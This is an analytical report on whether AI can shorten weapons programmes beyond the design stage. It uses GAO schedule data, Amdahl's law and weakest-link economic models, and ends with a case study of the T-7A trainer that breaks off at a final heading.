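# Does AI speed up weapons development beyond design? Bottlenecks in testing, production, logistics and procurement

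## How weapons get from design to the field, and the dispute over AI

Weapons development is the work of turning a military need into equipment that a trained unit can use and maintain. Besides a design, a new missile or aircraft needs money, a contract, prototypes, tests, a production line, spare parts and trained operators. Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps engineers with design and calculation, and some governments expect it to bring new weapons into service much sooner. Sceptics reply that testing, production and procurement (the government's buying process) take most of the time, so faster design will do little to change when troops receive new weapons. Proponents answer that AI will speed up those stages too.

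The United States publishes the fullest record of how long this process takes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the most expensive weapons every year. It published its latest review, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), in July.

### The stages

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and funding | A military service states what the weapon must do and asks for money | Senior officers and Pentagon officials; Congress for the budget | Thinking, then waiting for decisions |
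| Contracting | Officials invite bids, compare them and sign with a company | Contracting officers and their superiors | Paperwork and waiting |
| Design | Engineers settle the shape, components and software | The company, under review by a government programme office | Thinking, mostly at computers |
| Prototype building | Workshops make the first examples | The company and the programme office | Physical work |
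| Testing | Engineers check performance; military users then try the weapon under realistic combat conditions | Test organisations, then the officials who judge their results | Physical work, with much analysis |
| Production | Factories and their suppliers make the weapon in quantity | Pentagon officials approve the start; Congress pays for the quantity | Physical work, with planning |
| Supply and upkeep | The service delivers weapons and spare parts, trains crews and makes repairs | The service and its commands | Physical work, with forecasting |

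The kind of work involved matters most to the dispute over AI. Software can take over some of the thinking, but it cannot pour a casting or fly a test aircraft to the range. It shortens the wait for a decision only when the official is waiting for paperwork.

Formal reviews separate some of these stages. At what the Pentagon calls milestone A, a programme begins to mature its technology; at milestone B, it starts full engineering development; at milestone C, it enters production, typically at a low rate. A designated official approves the programme's strategy at each major decision point. Congress votes on funding annually, on a separate schedule from these milestones, and lawmakers will probably resist giving up that control, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Defense Industrial Base*. According to the website Legis1's summary of a June 2026 GAO report, programmes also have to secure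 long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. This gives officials a reason to sign large development contracts early.

The table follows what GAO calls linear development, in which officials fix the requirements at the start and the stages follow in sequence. Real programmes often return to design after a test or a half-built ship exposes a fault. In November 2025 the Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Manufacturing caused little of that delay. Both cases are evidence against a simple version of the sceptical view, in which design is quick and everything physical is slow.

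Fielding here means that a trained unit has the weapon, can use it and can keep it working, so producing the weapon is not enough. The Army bought thousands of augmented-reality headsets for close combat, but after three acquisition efforts over eight years it still had no operational capability, according to GAO's June 2026 review of waste in weapons buying.

### What the 12-year average measures

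GAO puts the average time for a major programme to deliver its first capability at just over 12 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson, 2026) gives the previous edition's figure as almost 12 years. Part of the rise is due to programmes entering and leaving the portfolio each year.

The review covers 104 programmes with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion, but the average concerns only the 75 "major defense acquisition programs", a legal category mostly made up of programmes expected to spend over $1 billion on development or $4.5 billion on procurement. Another 23 programmes use a faster route, meant to last no more than five years, and six have yet to start formally. Of the 75, 43 have already delivered a first capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 have yet to deliver one and are expected to take an average of 149 months. The remaining 15 have no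 date or a classified one. The average for the 60 programmes with dates is about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so "over 12 years" fits the plans for the unfinished programmes better than it fits the whole group.

The average covers the time from programme start, usually milestone B, to initial operational capability, the date on which the first units have the system and can operate and maintain it. It excludes the earlier years of basic research and debate over requirements, and the later years of equipping the rest of the force. For unfinished programmes, the end date is only planned and can slip. Six programmes dropped out of the average because they had no new dates after long delays. Eight others postponed events such as operational tests or production reviews without moving their final date, so GAO expects the average to keep rising. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons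 programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents the programmes' total duration of about 12 years as a delay.

The average is not broken down by stage, although such a breakdown would be the most useful evidence in the dispute over AI. GAO lists reasons for the delays, including immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results. Of 40 programmes that entered the faster route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. Maturing a technology takes both thought and experiment, so these reasons do not divide neatly into work AI can speed up and work it cannot.

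Lead time, which is how long the first usable unit takes to arrive, is a separate problem from output rate, which is how many units arrive per year after that. Suppose a missile takes ten years to reach its first battery and the factory then makes 200 a year. An AI tool that removes two years of design work brings the first missile forward to year eight, but the factory still makes 200 a year. For a country running short of ammunition, the output rate may matter more. *Manufacturing a New National Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the main American constraints are building weapons fast enough and buying them in quantity before a crisis. According to an article in War on the Rocks, restarting production can take years after a small supplier closes, because its tooling, skilled workers and qualification data are lost.

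### The sceptical argument

Soon after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared in early 2025, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy aerospace engineering officer, made the clearest case for physical limits in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He supposes an AI that can do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection, and asks what would still slow weapons development.

Lavelle argues that skilled human intelligence is at present the scarcest input at every step, from the first idea to the production line. If AI makes it abundant, the advantage passes to whoever has what is still scarce: laboratories, test ranges, factories, and networks that bring data back from combat. An AI may propose a new material, but a laboratory has to make and measure it. Wind tunnels and test ranges have to confirm that a prototype works. Somebody has to retool the assembly line, find the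 raw materials and hire the tradespeople, and general-purpose robots are still clumsy at much of that work. Without combat data, designers solve the wrong problem. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter. Pilots found the range and high-altitude performance of early versions disappointing, and engineers responded to their reports by fitting the Merlin engine.

Lavelle writes that the development cycle "will accelerate", and that the tempo of military innovation could go from decades to weeks. He advises building flexible factories and more test capacity now, which assumes that a country can expand the slow stages if it pays for them in time. The essay therefore supports the claim that physical capacity will set the pace, at a speed that depends on earlier investment. This is narrower than the claim sceptics often want from it, that AI will make little difference.

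His starting premise also supports the opposing view. If skilled thought is the scarcest input at every step today, and AI makes it abundant, then AI should help with planning tests and laying out production lines too. The size of the possible gain depends on how much of the time in those stages goes on thinking and how quickly a country can add to the other inputs, both of which are open questions. Amdahl's law and models of weakest-link production formalize this relationship.

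A related worry comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as dependent on a match between the pace of weapons programmes and the pace of science. They expect AI to speed up science and break that match. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. On this view, slow fielding becomes more dangerous as AI improves, because an opponent may find a way to counter a weapon before it enters service.

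### The rejoinder, stage by stage

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes an early, sweeping version of the opposing case. It envisions billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians inventing new technologies day and night. The more useful version makes a separate claim about each stage.

In testing, proponents claim that simulation can replace many physical trials. AI can make some simulations faster. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, a weather model reportedly 45,000 times faster than conventional methods. But even a fast simulation can replace a flight test only after someone has checked it against real flights. In production, planning software could schedule work, catch shortages early and help engineers prepare a production line. In logistics, the hope is that AI can forecast which parts will fail and where units will need them. In procurement,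 drafting tools could write and check the documents that contracts and safety rules require.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the strongest quantified case that AI will speed up more than design. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without any progress in robotics. He argues that aerospace manufacturing is mostly office work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration, legal work and sales take another 21–22%. The prices of components also include office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and qualification tests, whose cost is spread over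 few units.

The company accounts alone do not support Pimpale's tenfold cost reduction. If AI eliminated all spending on research, development and administration, the direct cost of making and launching the products would remain, at 31–51% of the original total, which is a two- to threefold saving. The rest would have to come from production engineers' salaries and from a collapse in suppliers' own costs, both of which Pimpale expects. Research budgets also include propellant, hardware and test facilities, which software does not replace. His figures measure money rather than time, and a qualification test that becomes cheaper to plan may still occupy the same vibration table for the same number of weeks.

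### The Pentagon's promise of hours

The US government has adopted a version of the rejoinder as policy. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Open Arsenal, is meant to speed up the path from technical intelligence, such as knowledge of an enemy's equipment, to new military capability, or in the strategy's words, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Other projects cover simulation (Ender's Foundry) and AI agents for office workflows (Enterprise Agents). The department plans to use the computing platform of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission as well.

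Little has been published about Open Arsenal since then. In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described it to a House subcommittee as an intelligence project that breaks down barriers between military and intelligence data (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In June, the officer's department, the CDAO, backed a four-day event in San Diego where participants were to build software to support it. Neither account mentions a physical weapon. "Hours" is plausible for a software update or a new jamming setting, but the department has published no evidence that it is achievable for anything a factory must make.

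Elsewhere in the memo, the Department of War describes testing, certification and contracting as "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The department thus acknowledges that design is not the only slow stage, and much of its remedy is administrative. Stanley reported that his office had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days, which he credited to a faster process rather than an AI tool. Unlike speeding up a test, waiving it means losing the information it would have produced, so a fault it would have caught may surface only after a unit has the weapon.

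American officials have long made such promises. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives examples from missile defence, lasers and the Navy's electromagnetic rail gun. Officials called the rail gun revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021 after spending 15 years and about $500 million on it, partly because of barrel wear and the ships' limited electrical power. The article concludes that people overrate new technology in the short run and underrate it in the long run.

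There is less evidence from China. On 27 May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that AI was massively increasing the speed of Chinese weapons development. According to UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a summary from a Mexican university, the article was based on a study of ChatBearing, a Chongqing University tool that cuts the time needed to design rolling bearings from several hours to under three minutes. That is a large gain for one component, but it doesn't show that whole weapons cycles have shrunk from years to months. Experts told Euronews that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear (Desmarais, 2026).

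### Stays, moves or dissolves

Both sides of the dispute refer to bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the stage that limits how fast a weapon gets from design to the field, so speeding up the other stages gains little. AI could affect a bottleneck in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

The bottleneck stays if the limiting stage takes as long as before. Designers finish early but wait for a test slot, so the first unit receives the weapon on nearly the old date. The bottleneck moves if AI speeds up the limiting stage and another stage soon becomes the limit. For example, simulation might clear the queue at the test range, and a shortage of rocket motors might then set the date. The programme gets shorter, though by less than the gain at the range would suggest. The bottleneck dissolves if the limiting stage speeds up and no other stage keeps the programme near its old length. Some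 stage will always be the slowest, so the test for this outcome is whether the whole programme has become much shorter.

AI might remove the bottleneck in a weapon's lead time without removing the one in its production rate. For example, the first missile might arrive years earlier, while the same supplier of rocket motors still limits how many are delivered each year.

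## What Amdahl's law and weakest-link models imply

Whether a bottleneck stays, moves or disappears depends partly on arithmetic. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when one part of it becomes faster. Weakest-link models, from economics, are more general and describe production in which the scarcest input holds back the rest. Sceptics of AI's effect on weapons development rely on both, usually without stating either. Writing them out shows which of the sceptics' claims follow from arithmetic and which need evidence.

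### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that the machine can split among them, while the rest takes as long as before. The same reasoning applies to any job whose parts follow one another.

Suppose a job takes time T, and a new tool makes a share p of it faster by a factor s. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T, and the improved part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole job:

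speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p). A tool that speeds up a quarter of the job can therefore never make the whole job more than 1.33 times as fast.

A weapons programme has several stages, and AI may speed up each by a different amount. Let f₁, f₂ and so on stand for the share of the original time that each stage takes, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the factor by which each speeds up. A stage then takes f/s of the original total, and adding the stages gives the many-stage form of the law:

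total speedup = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

A stage that AI does not affect has s = 1. A stage that gets slower, perhaps because its staff now have more designs to check, has s below 1. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model of AI-assisted work on the same formula and describes Amdahl's law as ultimately just algebra. Everyone in the dispute over weapons can accept the formula and still disagree about the shares, the speedups, and whether the shares stay the same once people start using the new tools.

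### A worked example

The programme below is invented. Its 12-year total is close to GAO's average for major American programmes, but the split between stages is illustrative. All figures except the speedups are in years.

| Stage | Before AI | Design 10 times faster | Instant design | Other stages halved | Other stages halved, design 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
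| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Prototypes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Production start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9.3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Making design ten times faster saves 2.7 years, of which the first doubling of speed saves 1.5. Going from ten times faster to instant saves only another 0.3 years. A rival that designed at fifty times the original speed would finish about three months sooner than a developer at ten times. If these shares were realistic, a lead in design software alone would soon have little effect on fielding dates.

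Halving the length of the other four stages saves more time than making design instant. This supports the proponents' stage-by-stage case, which needs only moderate gains as long as they are broad. Faster design also speeds up the programme more once the other stages are shorter. It still saves 2.7 years, now out of 7.5 rather than 12, so the programme goes 1.56 times as fast instead of 1.29. But if any one stage stays the same length, the programme can't be shorter than that stage. For example, if contracting still takes two years, the programme takes at least two years.

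The factor s is the speedup of the whole stage, which is usually smaller than the speedup of the software used in it. Suppose engineers' own reviews and decisions take up a fifth of the design stage, and AI does the other four-fifths ten times faster. Amdahl's law then applies within the stage, so design becomes about 3.6 times faster, and the programme takes 9.84 years instead of the 9.3 it would take if the whole stage were ten times faster. Liang argues that the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting an AI's work grows in proportion to the size of the task until the AI can handle the whole task alone, though automatic checks could weaken that result. In software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) gives evidence that human review limits the gains from AI-written code in a similar way.

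*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, distinguishes between speeding up tasks that AI already does and taking over tasks that only people could do before. Faster work raises s, but the gain is limited by a ceiling that rises only when AI takes over new tasks and so raises p. In the design stage just described, making the software a hundred times faster instead of ten saves less than three months, whereas keeping it at ten times and extending it from 80% to 95% of the design work saves nearly five. A large speedup on one engineering calculation is therefore weak evidence of how much faster a whole programme will go, and the share of the work the tool can do matters more.

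### Overlapping stages

The formula adds up the time each stage takes, which is correct only if each stage waits for the one before it. In practice some stages overlap, so planners look for the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest and sets the finishing date. Speeding up work outside that path does not bring the date forward.

Suppose the company in the example starts testing and preparing its production line at the same time, once the prototypes are ready. The programme then takes 10 years, seven to finish the prototypes and three to test them. The two years of production work finish during testing, so AI that halves this work does not change the end date. AI that cuts testing from three years to one saves only one year, because the production work then takes longer than testing and becomes the bottleneck. An Amdahl calculation based on the original shares would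 give a saving of two years.

The Pentagon's traditional process is close to the sequential case. GAO contrasts it with that of leading companies, which design, validate and deliver products in overlapping cycles. The additive formula should therefore fit a traditional programme better than a commercial one, and the Pentagon could save time by overlapping stages, even without speeding up any of them. But a company that sets up its factory before testing ends may have to change the tooling if a test exposes a fault.

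Amdahl's law also assumes the job stays the same size. Liang cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl based on the observation that people with faster computers often take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones early. A programme office could likewise use AI to compare fifty missile designs instead of five. The missile might be better but would arrive no sooner, so a study of delivery dates would show no effect, even if engineers valued the tool highly.

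### Rework

Assuming that each stage takes a fixed share of development time is most misleading when a fault sends a programme back to design. The second round of flight tests may appear in records as "testing" even though a design error caused it.

In the invented programme, design, prototypes and testing take eight years together. Suppose they consist of three equal loops of two years and eight months, each with a year of design, eight months of building and a year of testing. If better design makes one loop unnecessary, the programme takes 9.33 years, almost the same as if design were ten times faster. Each remaining loop takes as long as before, but AI has reduced the total time spent building and testing prototypes because a design with fewer faults needs fewer loops.

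If the programme needs one loop fewer and design is ten times faster in the remaining two, it takes about 7.5 years, the same as if every stage except design took half as long. This may be the best argument that AI-assisted design alone could matter a great deal. But if hurried design adds a fourth loop, the programme takes about 11 years even with design ten times faster, and most of the gain is lost.

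Bain's *Engineering Speed Is Reshaping Defense Competition*, a consultancy's account of the industry, reports that many delays begin with early design decisions that make a weapon complicated to produce, and that early testing makes large redesigns less likely. This approach adds testing at the start to save time later. Whether AI removes rounds of redesign depends on whether it can predict the faults that tests would otherwise find, which is harder than producing drawings quickly.

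### Weakest-link production

Amdahl's law is about time, but economists have developed a related idea about quality, Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), explains that the 1986 *Challenger* accident partly inspired the model. The space shuttle broke apart because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets, too brittle to hold.

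Kremer's model multiplies the quality of the separate tasks instead of adding it. In its simplest form, if q₁ to qₙ are the chances that each of n tasks succeeds, and B is the value of the product when all of them do, then expected output is

Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a missile needs ten components and each works 99% of the time, the missile works about 90% of the time. With a hundred such components, it works about 37% of the time. If one of ten components works only half the time, the missile works at most half the time, even if the other nine never fail.

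*The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a similar weakness in modern weapons, where one faulty line of code or one badly matched interface can cause problems throughout a network of connected systems. If AI lets engineers design weapons with more interacting parts, each added part is another term in Kremer's product and another thing to test. Faster design could then lengthen the testing stage.

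For quantities, economists usually use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the inputs are X₁ to Xₙ and their weights a₁ to aₙ add up to one, output is

Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + … + aₙXₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, r is negative, so the term for a plentiful input becomes very small and the terms for scarce inputs dominate the sum. As σ falls towards zero, output approaches the smallest of the inputs, whatever their weights. At σ = 1, the formula becomes a weighted product like Kremer's, except that these inputs have no upper limit.

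The next table shows how strongly the result depends on σ. All inputs start at 1, and the one that improves has a quarter of the weight, as design does in the worked example.

| Elasticity σ | Output when the input improves tenfold | Output when it improves without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.54 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 1.78 | No ceiling |

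The row for 0.5 repeats the results for faster design, and this is no coincidence. When σ is one half, r is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + … + aₙ/Xₙ)

This is a weighted harmonic mean. With time shares as the weights and stage speedups as the inputs, it is Amdahl's law for many stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) draws the same connection. The elasticity of one half follows from adding up the times of sequential stages, so nobody had to measure it for weapons programmes. For lead time, the useful evidence is therefore about stage lengths, overlap and rework, and arguing about the value of σ adds little.

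Under Amdahl's law, speeding up any stage brings the completion date forward a little, but the rate of production can depend entirely on the scarcest part. Suppose each missile needs one rocket motor, one seeker and one warhead, and suppliers can deliver 200 motors, 400 seekers and 300 warheads a year. The factory can make 200 missiles a year, and doubling the output of seekers with AI would not change that. Because the parts are needed in fixed proportions, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is close to zero, and only a larger supply of motors would raise output, at least until someone redesigns the missile to use a different motor.

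### Moving money to the scarce stage

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models research and development as a set of tasks, which for a product could include design, prototyping and testing. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

Suppose machines account for a third of a laboratory's spending, σ is one half, and the machines become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of 1.5. Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory can move the money it spent on machine tasks to human ones. The human tasks then receive 1.5 times as much money, which multiplies the gain by another 1.5.

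A weapons programme could therefore spend its savings from design on more test flights or a second production line. But the model takes prices as given, so the laboratory can buy as much of the scarce input as it can afford at the usual price. A fully booked test range cannot sell extra weeks to a programme with money left over, though it may be able to expand in a few years. How far the 2.25 applies to weapons therefore depends on how quickly spending adds physical capacity. Lavelle's advice to build factories and test facilities early also relied on an assumption about that speed.

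The paper's other results are less encouraging for proponents. Laboratory machines include telescopes, centrifuges and buildings as well as computers. If AI can improve only half of the machine inputs, the gain falls from 2.25 to 1.44. In weapons development, wind tunnels and vibration tables would be among the inputs that AI does not improve.

In this model, the share of tasks AI can do matters far more than how productive it is at them. With unlimited machine productivity and the same assumptions, automating a quarter of the work people now do makes progress at most four times as fast. Automating 90% raises the limit to 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks. Benjamin Jones therefore expects very large gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones where experiments take up much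 of the effort.

Evidence for an elasticity of one half in research comes from an earlier study that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median field had an elasticity of about one half. However, the study compared teams of different people, so it shows how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. It did not test whether a simulation can make up for a missing test range.

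### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply weakest-link production to the whole American economy. In their model, output requires many tasks, and an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper, and automation occurs when they switch from workers to machines. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

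The paper sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, based mostly on indirect evidence. A review of many studies found an average elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks. It also cites spending on computing. Chips have improved by a factor of tens of millions since the 1970s, yet the share of business income spent on computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share on it.

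The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics do not record which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. In private business, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at their own tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

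The calculation also assumes that firms, on average, automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Machines could play chess and do large calculations early on, but walking and handling objects remain difficult for them. In weapons work, machines would take over engineering calculation early and fitting a cable harness late. But the assumption ranks tasks by labour cost, and a two-year wait for a slot at a test range takes little labour, so it has no natural place in the ranking.

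Some of their simplest results don't depend on a forecast. If software, about 2% of the economy, became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, national income would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI made all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, infinitely productive, income would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more than triple at σ = 0.75. These figures come from the formula behind the last column of the table above, and they show how much of the pessimism depends on the value of σ, which is uncertain.

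For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. (An infinite income is a sign that growth has outrun the equations, and shouldn't be read as a literal forecast.)

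The draft is preliminary, and the projections have changed a good deal between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarizes a February talk in which full automation led to infinite income only after about two centuries. By May, the faster case in Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) reached 13% growth in 2040.

None of this describes a weapons programme, and the projections don't show when one would become shorter. The historical part of the paper is more useful, and it supports sceptics less than the title suggests. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most progress came from extending machines to more tasks. Design tools that never reach testing or production resemble that scenario. But over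 the same history, machines kept taking over tasks that once needed people, at roughly 2% of the remaining tasks a year.

### The critics

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as an account of past automation but doubts it as a guide to AI. Their model assumes that new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across all tasks. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because that research is the most profitable. If flight testing delays every missile programme, inventors have a strong reason to work on cheaper targets, better sensors and trusted simulations. The incentive is weaker for weapons than in an ordinary market, because a contractor that shortens testing may not be the one that profits, and the government owns many of the test ranges.

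Coey's other objections concern what the model leaves out. AI agents could form a separate supply of digital workers that grows with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labour. Better machines could also make people more productive at the tasks they still do, but the model assumes each task is done entirely by a machine or entirely by a worker. For example, a technician with an AI assistant may find a fault in half the time without being replaced. Decades of past data may also be a poor guide if AI changes how research works. Coey acknowledges that listing such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

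Firms may also rearrange the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. In this model, a modest improvement in AI may bring little gain at one point and a large one at another. Suppose AI can simulate a part and write up the results, but an engineer has to check the simulation in between. Once the engineer can safely skip that check, the handovers before and after it disappear too. A physical test would still break the chain, so a long run of automated steps is more likely before the first prototype and after the test data come in.

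Bayesian Investor, a blogger, attributes the disagreement to timing. He accepts that weak links exist but expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around the end of this decade, and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak link. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of what recent AI can do.

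AI has progressed very fast at cognitive tasks, and Bayesian Investor's forecast rests on his claim that this progress will carry over to physical ones. That robots will be able to assemble a rocket motor is a prediction, and his post supports it only with early demonstrations of robot dexterity. The elasticity would also still matter, because he expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy, and the same formula would apply to them. Even if robots replaced scarce welders, weapons development could still be delayed by a lack of airspace or explosive ingredients, or by the wait for a vote in Congress. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning that the last links can take a long time. Driverless cars completed a Pentagon-sponsored desert race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

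### What each side would need to show for weapons

Testing and production could take a long time today and still be shortened. Three years of testing might consist of one year of flying, one year of waiting for the range and one year of analysing data and repairing faults. AI could shorten the analysis, better design could prevent some of the faults, and more ranges could reduce the wait. Only the year of flying is set by physical limits, and simulation might shorten even that. To argue that these stages will limit AI's effect, a sceptic therefore needs records that divide each stage by the reasons for its length, evidence that the slow parts lie on the critical path, and evidence that a government couldn't buy enough extra capacity in the years that matter. A programme that designed a weapon much faster but fielded it almost no sooner would be good evidence, provided the faster design did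 not also produce a better weapon.

A tool that writes a test plan in an hour instead of a month speeds up a programme only if the programme was waiting for the plan. To show that AI delivers weapons earlier, proponents would need evidence that whole stages became shorter or that programmes went through fewer rounds of redesign, and that the first trained unit received a working weapon sooner than it would have without AI. The comparison should hold the standard of testing constant, so that waived tests do not count as gains. It should also separate the effect of AI from that of other changes made at the same time, such as simpler contracts or fixed requirements. To show a higher output rate, proponents would need evidence of a larger supply of whichever part is scarcest.

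Even moderate gains outside design can shorten a programme substantially. In the hypothetical programme, cutting the time spent on contracting, prototypes, testing and production start by a third saves three years, as much as making design instant. Doing both shortens the programme from 12 years to six.

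## The T-7A trainer: quick digital design, slow delivery

The T-7A Red Hawk is close to the strongest example sceptics could have, because its engineers designed it quickly but the US Air Force is still waiting to use it. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab developed this two-seat jet to train pilots for modern fighters, replacing the T-38, which first flew more than 60 years ago. The Air Force buys it through the same process as a major weapons programme, although it is not a weapon. Boeing relied on digital engineering, which means designing and managing an aircraft through shared computer models instead of drawings and documents. These tools predate current AI, so the T-7A is indirect evidence about what AI would do.

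### From computer screen to training base

Boeing took the T-7A from a design on a computer screen to a first flight in 36 months, according to *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (Jackson, 2020), an article on the company's website. The first prototype flew in December 2016, so design began around the end of 2013. In September 2018 the Air Force gave Boeing a contract worth up to $9.2 billion for 351 aircraft and 46 simulators. Boeing did not expect the first unit to be ready until 2024.

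The first T-7A built to represent the production version flew on 28 June 2023, according to *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). The Air Force approved production on 23 April 2026, more than two years later than its 2018 plan scheduled, and ordered 14 aircraft for $219 million.

| Period | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype building, to first flight (December 2016) | 36 | 22% |
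| Competition, to contract (September 2018) | 21 | 13% |
| To first flight of a production-representative aircraft (June 2023) | 57 | 35% |
| To production approval (April 2026) | 34 | 21% |
| To planned initial operational capability (August 2027) | 16 | 10% |
| Total | 164 | 100% (before rounding) |

The last date, when the Air Force will declare the trainer ready, is only a plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* gives a goal of 2027, and Ryan, in *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie*, gives August 2027. In November, Seck (2026), in *Too easy to fly?*, still described 2027 as the earliest possible date. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7A Red Hawk* gives 2028. GAO reported in July that users would finish testing the initial capabilities only by April 2028, and that some lower-priority engineering tests would last until May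 2029. If the Air Force keeps to August 2027, it will declare the trainer ready before users finish those initial tests. Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas will not start replacing its T-38s until 2034, according to Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Selects Up To 131 T-7As For Sheppard AFB*.

Almost six years of the decade-long delay that press reports often attribute to the trainer came before Boeing started work under the contract, so those years aren't evidence about the limits of digital design. The ten-year figure comes from GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), which compares the schedule with a 2010 estimate that the aircraft would be in use by 2017. The 2010 plan had development starting in November 2012, but Air Force decisions about funding and priorities helped delay the contract until September 2018.

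### What the fast phase was worth

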